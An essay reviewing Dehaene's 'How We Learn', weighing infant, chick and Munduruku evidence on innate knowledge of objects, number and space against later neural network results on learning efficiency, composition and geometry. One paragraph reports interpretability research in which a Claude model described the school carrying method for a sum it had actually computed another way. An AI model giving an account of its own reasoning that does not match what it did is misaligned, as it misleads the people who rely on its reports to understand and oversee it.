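Dehaene uses the size of the genome to show that much of what we know cannot be innate. Human DNA has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁵ connections. At one bit per connection, a full description of the brain would be over 100,000 times the size of the genome. The real gap is larger, because it takes about 36 bits to pick out one neuron from 86 billion. If every connection needed that many, the description would be six million times as large as the genome.

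The genome therefore cannot specify the connections one by one. Chance could settle some of the details, but random wiring contains no information about French or a grandmother's face, so that has to be learned. Dehaene points out that limited storage in the genome cannot be the only reason animals learn. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, few enough for its genes to determine every connection, yet it learns which smells and temperatures go with food. Learning lets an animal adjust to new conditions within minutes, while evolution would take generations.

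The argument doesn't settle which structures are innate, because a short rule can build a large structure, as LeNet's 156 numbers do. Dehaene makes a similar point against researchers who thought the genome was too small to lay out specialised brain areas, noting that the same genome reliably builds a four-chambered heart. He also cites Alan Turing's explanation of stripes and spots, which can form without a detailed plan when a process amplifies itself locally and inhibits itself at a distance.

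In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Anthony Zador and colleagues tested how far such compression can go. They compressed the connections of trained networks into artificial "genomes" several orders of magnitude smaller. Before any training, some networks grown from these genomes performed almost as well as the trained originals. Six billion bits could therefore easily hold an innate expectation about objects, but only experiments can determine whether babies have one.

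### Objects

Elizabeth Spelke and others use the term core knowledge for early expectations about objects, number, space and people that they consider innate. *Core Knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) gives three principles for objects: they hold together as they move, follow connected paths, and do not act on each other at a distance.

In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman let five-month-olds watch a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. The babies looked longer when the screen swung all the way, as if the box had vanished, than when it stopped at the box, even though they were already used to the full swing. Babies of two and a half months also seem to expect objects to move along continuous paths. Andréa Aguiar and Baillargeon found that they looked longer when a toy disappeared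 behind one screen and came out from behind another without crossing the gap between them.

Even by two and a half months, a baby who is awake for eight hours a day has had about 600 hours to watch the world. The evidence from newborns is mixed. When a screen hides the middle of a stick and the two visible ends move together, four-month-olds expect a single stick. Alan Slater and colleagues found in 1990 that newborns looked longer at a whole stick afterwards, as if they had seen two separate pieces. Eloisa Valenza and colleagues got the opposite result in 2006 by making the stick jump between positions, which newborns may find easier to see than smooth movement. So newborns may have the expectation but often lack the eyesight to use it.

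Babies are much slower to learn how objects support each other. Dehaene says they first accept that an object can stay up in the air, then that any contact will hold it up, then that it must rest on top of something. Baillargeon and colleagues found that babies are about six and a half months old before they expect a box to fall if too little of its base is on the platform. This fits Dehaene's picture of a child rejecting one theory after another, but it weakens one of his arguments for innateness. He says we need not learn the basic laws of objects because they hold everywhere humans live, but babies have to learn that unsupported objects fall, which is also true everywhere.

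The best evidence that object knowledge can be innate comes from chicks, because experimenters can control everything they see after hatching. Justin Wood, Spelke and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in virtual worlds. Chicks that had never seen one object hide another still searched for a hidden object in the right place. Other chicks saw thousands of events in which an object vanished behind one screen and reappeared from behind another, but never saw a normal event. They also searched as if objects stay where they disappear.

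This supports innateness but not Bayesian learning. Suppose a chick began with odds of a million to one against teleporting objects, and each event it saw was only twice as likely if objects teleport as if they don't. Twenty events would bring the odds to about even, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Dehaene describes innate knowledge as priors that experience revises, but in these chicks it was more like a fixed rule.

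### Number

In *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers* (2009), Izard, Sann and colleagues tested 48 babies who were 49 hours old on average. The babies heard syllables in groups of a fixed size, such as four or twelve. After two minutes, with the sounds still playing, they saw pictures with the same number of shapes as syllables in a group, alternating with pictures that had a different number.

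| Numbers compared | Newborns who looked longer at the match |
|---|---|
| 4 and 12 | 15 of 16 |
| 6 and 18 | 15 of 16 |
| 4 and 8 | 11 of 16 |

The first two results are very unlikely to be due to chance, and two-day-olds have hardly had time to learn which sounds go with which pictures. However, another 50 babies dropped out, mostly because they were fussy. Earlier experiments on older infants had also given mixed results, with infants preferring the match in some, the mismatch in others, and neither in the rest.

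It is also uncertain whether the babies responded to number itself. The groups of sounds all lasted equally long, so twelve syllables came faster than four. The shapes were all the same size, so twelve covered more of the picture. A baby who linked faster sounds with a larger coloured area would pass the test without any idea of number. Inserm's *Neonates are able to make connections between space, time and number* (2014) describes an experiment by some of the same researchers in which newborns made connections of this general kind. The safest conclusion is that newborns have a rough sense of quantity that works across sight and hearing.

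This sense becomes more precise with age. According to Coubart (2014), newborns need a ratio of 1 to 3, six-month-olds 1 to 2 and nine-month-olds 2 to 3. But newborns failed with 2 against 6 even though they succeeded with 3 against 9, so infants may handle very small numbers differently, by keeping track of each object.

That possibility matters for the most famous experiment on infant arithmetic, which Karen Wynn published in 1992. Five-month-olds saw a Mickey Mouse doll on a stage. A screen rose to hide it, and a hand added a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, babies looked longer at one doll than at two. Other babies saw one of two dolls removed, and they looked longer if two remained. Wynn concluded that humans have innate arithmetical abilities.

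Her results were only just significant (p = .046 and .047, the second on a more lenient one-sided test), which Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019) treats as a warning sign. Some later attempts to replicate them succeeded and others failed. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017), in *Babies and Math*, combined 12 studies of 550 infants and found that they looked longer at the wrong answer by 0.34 standard deviations on average. Four checks suggested that publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often, was minor or moderate. A fifth put the true effect near zero, although critics consider that method too harsh on small studies. The effect was clear in puppet shows but not on computer screens. Puppeteers know which outcome is wrong and might influence the babies, but the difference between the two kinds of display could also be due to chance.

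Even if the effect is real, infants need not be doing arithmetic to show it. Simon, Hespos and Rochat, in *Do infants understand simple arithmetic*, replicated Wynn's result but noted that knowledge of how objects behave could explain it. A baby who remembers two particular dolls will notice that one is missing without adding anything. In 1999, Claudia Uller and colleagues supported this explanation by showing that infants looked longer at the wrong answer if they saw the first object on the stage before the screen went up, but not if both objects went behind a screen that was already there. The sum was the same in both versions, but the objects were harder to picture in the second.

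In 1997, Dehaene, Étienne Koechlin and Jacques Mehler tested whether babies just remember locations by putting the objects on a rotating tray, which made their positions unpredictable. Infants still looked longer at impossible outcomes overall, but when Christodoulou and colleagues examined the groups separately, the effect was reliable only for subtraction. Babies who prefer looking at two objects would show the same pattern. Moore and Cocas, in *Perception Precedes Computation* (2006), reproduced Wynn's effect using her kind of analysis, but a fuller analysis showed that boys did not behave as she would have predicted.

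Dehaene answers the tracking explanation with an experiment that used numbers too large to track. In *Large-Number Addition and Subtraction by 9-Month-Old Infants*, Koleen McCrink and Wynn (2004) showed nine-month-olds 5 + 5 and 10 − 5, controlling for the total area and outline of the objects. They reported that the babies looked longer at wrong answers. But each group had only 13 infants. One group looked at the wrong answer for 10.3 seconds and the right one for 7.4, while the other group's times, 9.1 and 8.0, could easily have differed by chance. This is promising evidence for a rough kind of addition, but the infants could have learned it in their first nine months.

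Chicks again provide a better test of innateness. Dehaene reports that they recognise numbers even when experimenters have kept them from seeing any objects since hatching. In 2009, Rosa Rugani and colleagues found an ability closer to arithmetic. They raised chicks with five identical objects, then hid some behind each of two screens and moved a few from one screen to the other. The three- and four-day-old chicks went to the screen that now hid more. These chicks had seen objects, but they had had very little time to learn to add and subtract.

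### Space

Dehaene writes that toddlers who have walked from A to B and then to C can return straight to A, even if they have been blind from birth. The classic evidence comes from one blind girl, Kelli, whom Barbara Landau, Henry Gleitman and Spelke studied in 1981. She was two and a half, so her success shows that a child can learn about space without sight, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is innate.

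Linda Hermer and Spelke found in 1994 that toddlers rely heavily on the shape of a room. They hid a toy in one corner of a rectangular room and turned each child around until she lost her bearings. The toddlers searched equally often in the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls. They did this even when a blue wall distinguished the two corners. Amy Learmonth and colleagues later found that toddlers did use a coloured wall in a larger room.

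Chicks apparently do not need experience with corners to use the shape of a rectangular enclosure. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reported in 2008 that chicks raised in round enclosures used this shape just as well as chicks raised with corners. The brains of young rats provide similar evidence. Some of their neurons, called grid cells, fire at regularly spaced points as the animal moves, and together act as a map. According to Dehaene, grid cells appear within a day or two of a rat's first explorations. This leaves little time for learning, but does not rule it out. He thinks that the cells organise themselves, much as hexagons form in cooling volcanic rock.

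In 2006, Dehaene, Véronique Izard, Pierre Pica and Spelke looked for geometric intuitions among the Munduruku, an indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon. They showed people with little or no schooling sets of six pictures, five of which shared a property such as parallel lines or a right angle, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The Munduruku chose correctly 67 per cent of the time, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing. They did about as well as American children, and both groups found similar items hard.

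In 2011, Izard and the same colleagues asked the Munduruku about geometric properties that nobody can see. The Munduruku said that only one line through a given point never meets another given line, and their estimates of the angles of a triangle added up to about 180 degrees. These results show that people can acquire basic geometry without school, but not that it is innate, because the Munduruku also grow up among edges, corners and paths. The researchers concluded that these intuitions develop during childhood, and younger American children had them only in part.

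### Minimal nativism

In his 2013 lecture *L'apprentissage bayésien*, Dehaene defended a more modest position he called "minimal nativism". He argued against the linguist Noam Chomsky that a Bayesian learner need not begin with detailed knowledge of each domain, and against Piaget that it must begin with a grasp of number, probability and inference, and with a way to build logical formulas. Such a learner could discover even very abstract principles, including causality.

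The lecture also listed objects, number and space as core knowledge, so he had not abandoned the stronger view. But *How We Learn* emphasizes that view much more. In it, Dehaene says we don't need to learn that the world contains objects, because evolution seems to have built this knowledge into our brains. He also thinks Chomsky was probably right that humans have an innate device for acquiring language.

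The two positions are compatible, since babies could be born with knowledge that they could also have learned. Dehaene's reasons are harder to reconcile. In the lecture, he said that innate knowledge of causality would not have made learning faster in the simulation by Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum. In the book, he says that more innate assumptions always make learning faster, provided they are correct. If learners can pick up general principles as quickly as the simulation suggests, being born with them would give little advantage.

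Innate knowledge is more useful when an animal needs it before it has had time to learn. A chick must follow its mother soon after hatching, but a human baby cannot search for a hidden toy until it is months old. Innate knowledge of objects is therefore more useful to chicks, and the results from chicks may not apply to babies. Dehaene could reply that humans inherited these abilities from distant ancestors who needed them early. That is plausible for number, since fish, salamanders and monkeys also distinguish quantities.

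### Number units and lessons from video

Researchers can use neural networks to test what a learner can do without core knowledge. In 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues showed pictures of dots to an untrained convolutional network with random connection strengths. Some units responded most to a particular number, such as four, and less to numbers further away, like the "number neurons" found in monkeys. This is because some units in earlier layers happen to respond more as dots are added, and others less. A later unit that adds their responses together can respond most to a number in between.

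Kim's result is compatible with a number sense at birth. If anything, it shows how newborns could have one without learning and without a gene for each number. Dehaene and colleagues have also proposed a model in which number neurons organise themselves from random connections. But Kim's result weakens the idea that evolution selected number neurons for arithmetic, because they may be a by-product of any layered visual system. Also, the response of a unit that responds most to four dots doesn't indicate whether four comes after three.

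The evidence on objects is a more serious challenge. In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on films of simple physical events. It learned to make larger prediction errors for impossible events than for possible ones, but only if they gave it a way to represent the scene as separate objects. Quentin Garrido, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and colleagues removed that requirement in 2025. Their network, V-JEPA, had no built-in notion of objects and was trained on ordinary videos with parts hidden, learning to predict an abstract description of the missing parts.

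They then tested the network much as researchers test infants, using its prediction error in place of looking time. On one set of paired films, V-JEPA's error was greater for the impossible film 98 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did well on whether hidden objects continue to exist and keep their shape, but worse on collisions. Networks that predicted individual pixels scored close to chance. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on only a week's worth of video did better than chance. Garrido and colleagues concluded that understanding intuitive physics does not require innate core knowledge.

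That conclusion is right about learners in general, although the network had learned only a limited amount. Later in 2025, some of the same researchers released a harder test with more realistic scenes, and most of the models they tried scored near chance while people scored almost perfectly. The network's result also removes one argument for innateness in babies, that nobody could learn about objects from watching alone. A week of video is 168 hours, far less than the roughly 600 hours of visual experience that a baby of two and a half months has had. The comparison is rough, because the network can go over the same clips many times and a young baby's sight is blurred. But it means that success at two and a half months cannot settle whether babies learned about objects or knew about them from the start. Only tests of newborns can settle that, and so far their results depend on how the stick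 moves.

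## Do machines need this structure to learn well?

V-JEPA learned about hidden objects although its designers had given it no notion of an object. In *How We Learn*, Dehaene lists six other things that he thought even a baby could do and most artificial systems could not: form abstract concepts, learn from little data, learn socially, learn from a single trial, apply a general rule to every case it covers (systematicity), and combine old skills to solve new problems (composition).

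He thought most of these gaps existed because networks lacked the slow search for rules. But he described such reasoning as the privilege of our species "(for now)", and he expected machines to compete with our brains "in the near future". He suspected that Bayesian algorithms would revolutionise machine learning.

Machines now compete with brains, but the revolution came from bigger neural networks. Most are transformers, which learn how much each part of their input should affect the others and have no built-in grammar or logic. If they have closed the gaps, Dehaene was right about the timing but may have been wrong about what machines were missing.

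### Abstract concepts

Dehaene complained that image networks relied on shallow features. A sticker could make a network mistake a banana for a toaster, and networks had trouble recognising a chair with one leg as a chair. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had measured the problem in 2019 with pictures that combined, for example, a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. People nearly always answered "cat", while networks usually answered "elephant". In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google closed most of this gap with a transformer that had 22 billion adjustable numbers. It classified pictures by shape 87 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people.

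That answers the complaint about texture, but an outline is a surface feature too. A chair with one leg and a chair with four have different outlines, but people can sit on both. A preference for shape does not show that a network has learned this.

### How much data?

Dehaene writes that DeepMind's network needed 900 hours of play to reach a reasonable level on Atari games, while a person needs two. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues gave their program EfficientZero two hours on each of 26 Atari games, and its median score beat that of human testers. EfficientZero learns a model of each game and uses it to try out moves in advance, which fits Dehaene's view of learning. But in 2023, Max Schwarzer and colleagues built a program that also reached human level without planning ahead. They used a larger network and made it reuse each bit of experience many times.

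People also have the advantage of prior knowledge. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a video game so that its ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like what they were. People took much longer to finish it, but a learning program did about as well as before. Prior knowledge therefore explains much of our speed, as Dehaene argues, although some of it, such as what a key is for, is learned rather than innate.

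For language, the gap between the data machines use and the data children need has grown. Dehaene cites estimates that children in most French families hear 500 to 1,000 hours of speech a year, while Tsimane children in the Bolivian Amazon hear about 60 and still become excellent speakers. At 150 words a minute, that is up to 90 million words in ten years for a French child and 5.4 million for a Tsimane child. In-Mind's *Does ChatGPT think like humans?* estimates 9.75 trillion words for GPT-4, a 2023 model. That is about 100,000 times the French figure and 1.8 million times the Tsimane one. Dehaene's estimate for the machines of his day was 20 to 1,000 times as much data as a child. Training sets have grown further since GPT-4, and Wilkins (2026) reported in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* that babies still learn language much more efficiently.

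These models also learn chemistry, law and dozens of languages, so a fairer comparison gives a network only as many words as a child hears. Alex Warstadt and colleagues have run such a competition, the BabyLM Challenge, since 2023. In the first year, the best networks trained on at most 100 million words and scored higher on the competition's tests of grammar and comprehension than models trained on trillions. But they went over the same text many times, and the word limit was still nearly 20 times what a Tsimane child hears in ten years.

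Dehaene also wrote that networks typically need thousands of trials to link a word such as "butterfly" to what it names. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested this kind of learning in 2024, using 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Their network learned only from the pictures and the words spoken at the time. It could not follow a speaker's gaze or use any of Dehaene's meta-rules, but it later chose the right picture out of four 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. However, the test covered only 22 words for visible things, and Dehaene's harder examples were words like "we" and "always".

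### One trial, and telling others

Dehaene illustrates learning from a single trial with an invented verb, "purget", which he notes readers can use at once in new sentences. A few months after the English edition came out, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI told their language model GPT-3 that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it. The model produced a sentence about people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes", with an odd spelling but the right tense.

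This is in-context learning, in which a model uses information in the current text without changing its network's connections. It lasts only as long as the text remains in the model's input. Permanent learning is less flexible. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as that a certain person composed a certain piece. The models could not then identify the piece's composer, although they could when the fact was included in the text. Dehaene's standard was that new information should join an existing network of knowledge, and these models met it only in context.

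Dehaene also wrote that a network's knowledge is locked in its connections and can't be extracted and shared selectively. Language models now put what they have learned into words for millions of people. In a sense, they also learn from others. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan (2026) argues that language contains abstractions that cultures have built up, and that any powerful enough learner exposed to it acquires a compressed model of the world.

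But a model's explanation may not match what it did. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer and another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its explanation was the school method of carrying the one. People also misreport how they reach their judgements, so this mismatch is a weak basis for contrasting them with machines. In July 2026, Dehaene discussed a related question in *Les grands modèles de langage ont-ils une conscience ?*, a CEA interview about whether language models are conscious. The interview followed an Anthropic study of ideas that Claude works with but does not necessarily put into words.

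### "Every number has a successor"

Dehaene wrote that the neural networks of the time could not represent a law as simple as "every number has a successor". By 2024, DeepMind's program AlphaProof was proving statements about every positive whole number. It solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, two in algebra and one in number theory, though some took up to three days. People translated the problems into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and a neural network then guided the search for proofs.

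Lean defines the whole numbers as zero and whatever you can reach from it by taking successors, so Dehaene's law is part of its foundations. Dehaene could rightly reply that Lean supplied the symbols and rejected the mistakes, but the network had to propose the steps, and mathematicians also rely on written symbols. Networks can now work with such laws, whether or not they have anything like symbols inside them.

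Machines have also become better at composition. Dehaene's example of their weakness was AlphaGo, which could not transfer its skill to a smaller Go board. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave people and a transformer a few instructions in nonsense words, some standing for colours and others for operations such as "repeat three times". Both then had to carry out new combinations of these words. The transformer, which had been trained on many small invented languages, did about as well as people, who got roughly 80 per cent right. It had no symbolic machinery, but Lake and Baroni had designed its training specifically to teach composition.

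In 2022, Yair Lakretz, Théo Desbordes, Dieuwke Hupkes and Dehaene tested language models on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", in which one clause sits inside another. Transformers chose the inner verb ("holds") almost perfectly when the sentence lacked a phrase like "near the cabinet", but did worse than chance when it included one. The team concluded that the models' grasp of syntax was brittle compared with that of humans.

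Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind objected that people in such experiments get instructions and practice, while the models got neither. When he put a few examples in the prompt, a larger model did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences. This is good evidence against the claim that the models are brittle, though it took a model trained on far more text than any person reads.

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, compared how people and neural networks reason. For example, if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cara, then Ann is taller than Cara. A learner who has stored everyone on a mental scale will find it easiest to compare people who are far apart on it, whereas one who works through the comparisons step by step will find those pairs hardest, because they need more steps.

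Forty people did better on pairs of items that were far apart in an order they had learned, but worse on far-apart pairs when the items were new and the comparisons were on the screen. Of 18 language models, 15 showed the same two patterns when comparing the populations of countries, which they had learned, and the heights of invented people, which they had to infer. This resembles Dehaene's division between fast recognition and slow reasoning, but a single network can do both without a separate symbolic system.

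### Squares, baboons and networks

Dehaene's best experimental case for symbols comes from geometry. In 2021, Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues showed people and baboons six four-sided shapes at a time. Five were the same shape in different sizes and orientations, and the sixth had one corner out of place. The study used 11 kinds of shape, from squares to quadrilaterals with no equal sides, equal angles, right angles or parallel lines.

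People found the odd shape out most easily among squares and rectangles, and made more errors as the shapes became less regular. This was true of French adults, young children and Himba adults in Namibia who had not been to school. The baboons did better than chance, but regularity did not affect their performance. A symbolic model that listed each shape's right angles, parallel lines and equal parts fitted the human errors, and a convolutional network fitted the baboons' errors.

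A second study, in 2022, described each shape as a program for drawing it. A square has a short program (draw a line, turn 90 degrees, repeat four times), while an irregular shape needs a separate instruction for each side and corner. People took longer to memorise shapes with longer programs and to pick them out afterwards. Dehaene and four colleagues generalised the idea that year in *Symbols and mental programs*, proposing that humans have several languages of thought, including ones for shapes, music and mathematics, each of which combines a few symbols into nested programs. They argued that the behaviour of other primates can be explained without such a language.

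In *Relational Constraints on Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity*, Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2023) interpret this work as implying that networks cannot match human intelligence, even in principle, without added symbols. They cite *How We Learn* for this view, but the book claims only that networks had not yet done so. To refute the stronger claim, they built a network that had to choose the odd shape using only the similarities between the six images.

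With standard training, the network's errors still matched the monkeys' (a correlation of 0.70) and not people's (0.005). After it was trained to treat shapes as similar if they shared right angles, parallel lines, equal sides or equal angles, its errors matched people's (0.72). A network can therefore have the human bias without any symbolic machinery, but this doesn't show that a network would discover the bias, because the training used the same list of features as the symbolic model.

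Campbell, Kumar and colleagues answered that objection in *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (2024) by testing networks that had not been trained on geometry. DINOv2 learned from images alone, and CLIP from images with captions. The researchers also tested all the networks on Geoclidean, a task in which the learner sees a few figures built from lines and circles and must decide whether a new one follows the same construction.

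| Learner | Training images | Errors on the odd-shape task | Correct on Geoclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 1.2 million | Like baboons' | 64% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | Like people's | 66% |
| CLIP | Far more than ResNet-50 | Like people's | 70% |
| People | | | 91% |

The odd-shape results are a serious problem for the argument from baboons to symbols. The amount of data is also plausible for a child. People move their eyes about three times a second, so a child who is awake for 12 hours a day makes 142 million glances in about three years. But photographs from the internet are full of buildings and screens, which Himba adults see much less often. The large networks also differ from ResNet-50 in design and training method, so the experiment cannot show that more data made the difference.

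The Geoclidean results favour Dehaene's view. The task depends on how the parts of a figure relate to each other, and the large networks were barely better at it than the small one. In the memory task, distances inside the networks and program length were equally good at predicting how long people took to choose a shape, but program length was better at predicting how long they took to memorise it.

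Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues have since looked for the symbols in the brain, and in 2025 they reported brain recordings from adults and six-year-olds looking at shapes. Convolutional networks matched the early activity in visual areas but not the later activity in parietal and frontal areas. A list of geometric features matched the later activity, and so did transformers. The researchers still favour a symbolic explanation, but their data no longer rule out a non-symbolic one.

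### Bayesian inference inside a network

Even a network with no symbols might learn in the way Dehaene describes if it weighs hypotheses by their probability. In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues argued that in-context learning does this implicitly. Suppose each document has a hidden topic. The best prediction of the next word is then

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, topic) × P(topic | text)

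where the sum runs over all topics. The last term is a posterior. A network that predicts perfectly must therefore act as if it had computed one, although its designers only asked it to predict words. Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for idealised text, and small networks that they trained on such text did learn in context.

Real networks are not perfect predictors, and there is a way to check them. Take the learner who thinks that single-coloured and mixed boxes are equally common. After one green ball, she gives the next ball a 3/4 chance of being green. If it is green, she will raise her estimate for the following ball to 5/6, and if it is red, she will lower it to 1/2. On average she expects

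3/4 × 5/6 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/4

which is where she started. A Bayesian's estimates never drift in a direction she could have predicted. In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes found that several language models failed this test on simple data such as coin flips, and concluded that their in-context learning was not Bayesian.

Departing from Bayes's rule can even help a network solve new problems. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers to find the line that best fits a set of points. Networks trained on few problems behaved like a Bayesian who assumes that every new problem is one of the old ones. When the training problems were varied enough, the networks solved problems that such a Bayesian would get wrong.

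Researchers can also train networks to be more Bayesian. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did this in 2023 by defining a prior over artificial languages, drawing many languages from it, and adjusting a network's starting connections until it could learn each one quickly. The network could then learn a new language from about as few examples as a symbolic Bayesian model needed.

In 2025, Linlu Qiu and colleagues asked language models to recommend flights by working out a user's preferences from her earlier choices. Most models improved little after the first round. Training them to imitate a Bayesian program, including its early wrong guesses, worked better than training them on the right answers. The improvement also carried over to online shopping. Dehaene's hunch about Bayesian algorithms may yet prove partly right, with such algorithms used to train language models.

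### Built in or learned?

The best evidence for building in structure comes from a program that Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published in 2015. It represents a handwritten character as a sequence of strokes, much like Dehaene's model of the letter A. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, it picked out another example of the same character from 20 candidates with an error rate of 3.3 per cent. The error rate was 4.5 per cent for people and 8 per cent for the best neural network in the comparison. But the program could only handle handwriting, and its designers had to define strokes for it.

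Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would expect such a lead to be temporary. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built in their own knowledge, only for general methods with more computing power to overtake them. Results since then have mostly supported him. However, Sutton was writing about which methods win as computing grows cheaper. Dehaene's claim is about how much a learner can get from little data, so a network that needs 100,000 times as many words as a child to speak well does not refute it.

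Language models also may not have gotten their structure from scale alone. Sutton said in a 2025 interview that they are partly a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. If Lupyan is right about the abstractions stored in language, a network trained on trillions of words gets much of the structure ready-made from people, who may have needed a language of thought to create it.

Many Bayesian modellers think the two approaches are compatible. They rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the hardware that runs the procedure. Bayes's rule describes the ideal solution to an inference problem, and a neural network is one way to approximate it. McCoy and Griffiths's network, for example, has a symbolic model's prior without using that model's symbols.

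This defends Dehaene's claim that the brain is a statistician, but it helps less with the language of thought, which he presents as something the brain really contains. His collaborator Sablé-Meyer also treats it as a claim about mechanism. In a talk at a 2025 Collège de France colloquium, *Dissecting the Language of Thought Hypothesis across Marr's Levels*, Sablé-Meyer set out to follow the hypothesis from computational accounts down to how the brain might implement it.

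At that level, evidence about neurons matters. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that this evidence already rules out Fodor's version of the language of thought, in which the brain processes digital symbols as a computer does. He thinks the evidence supports a looser version, in which some representations are structured like language but neurons process them non-digitally. If he is right, the brain's language of thought may be more like a large neural network than like the computer programs Dehaene compares it to.
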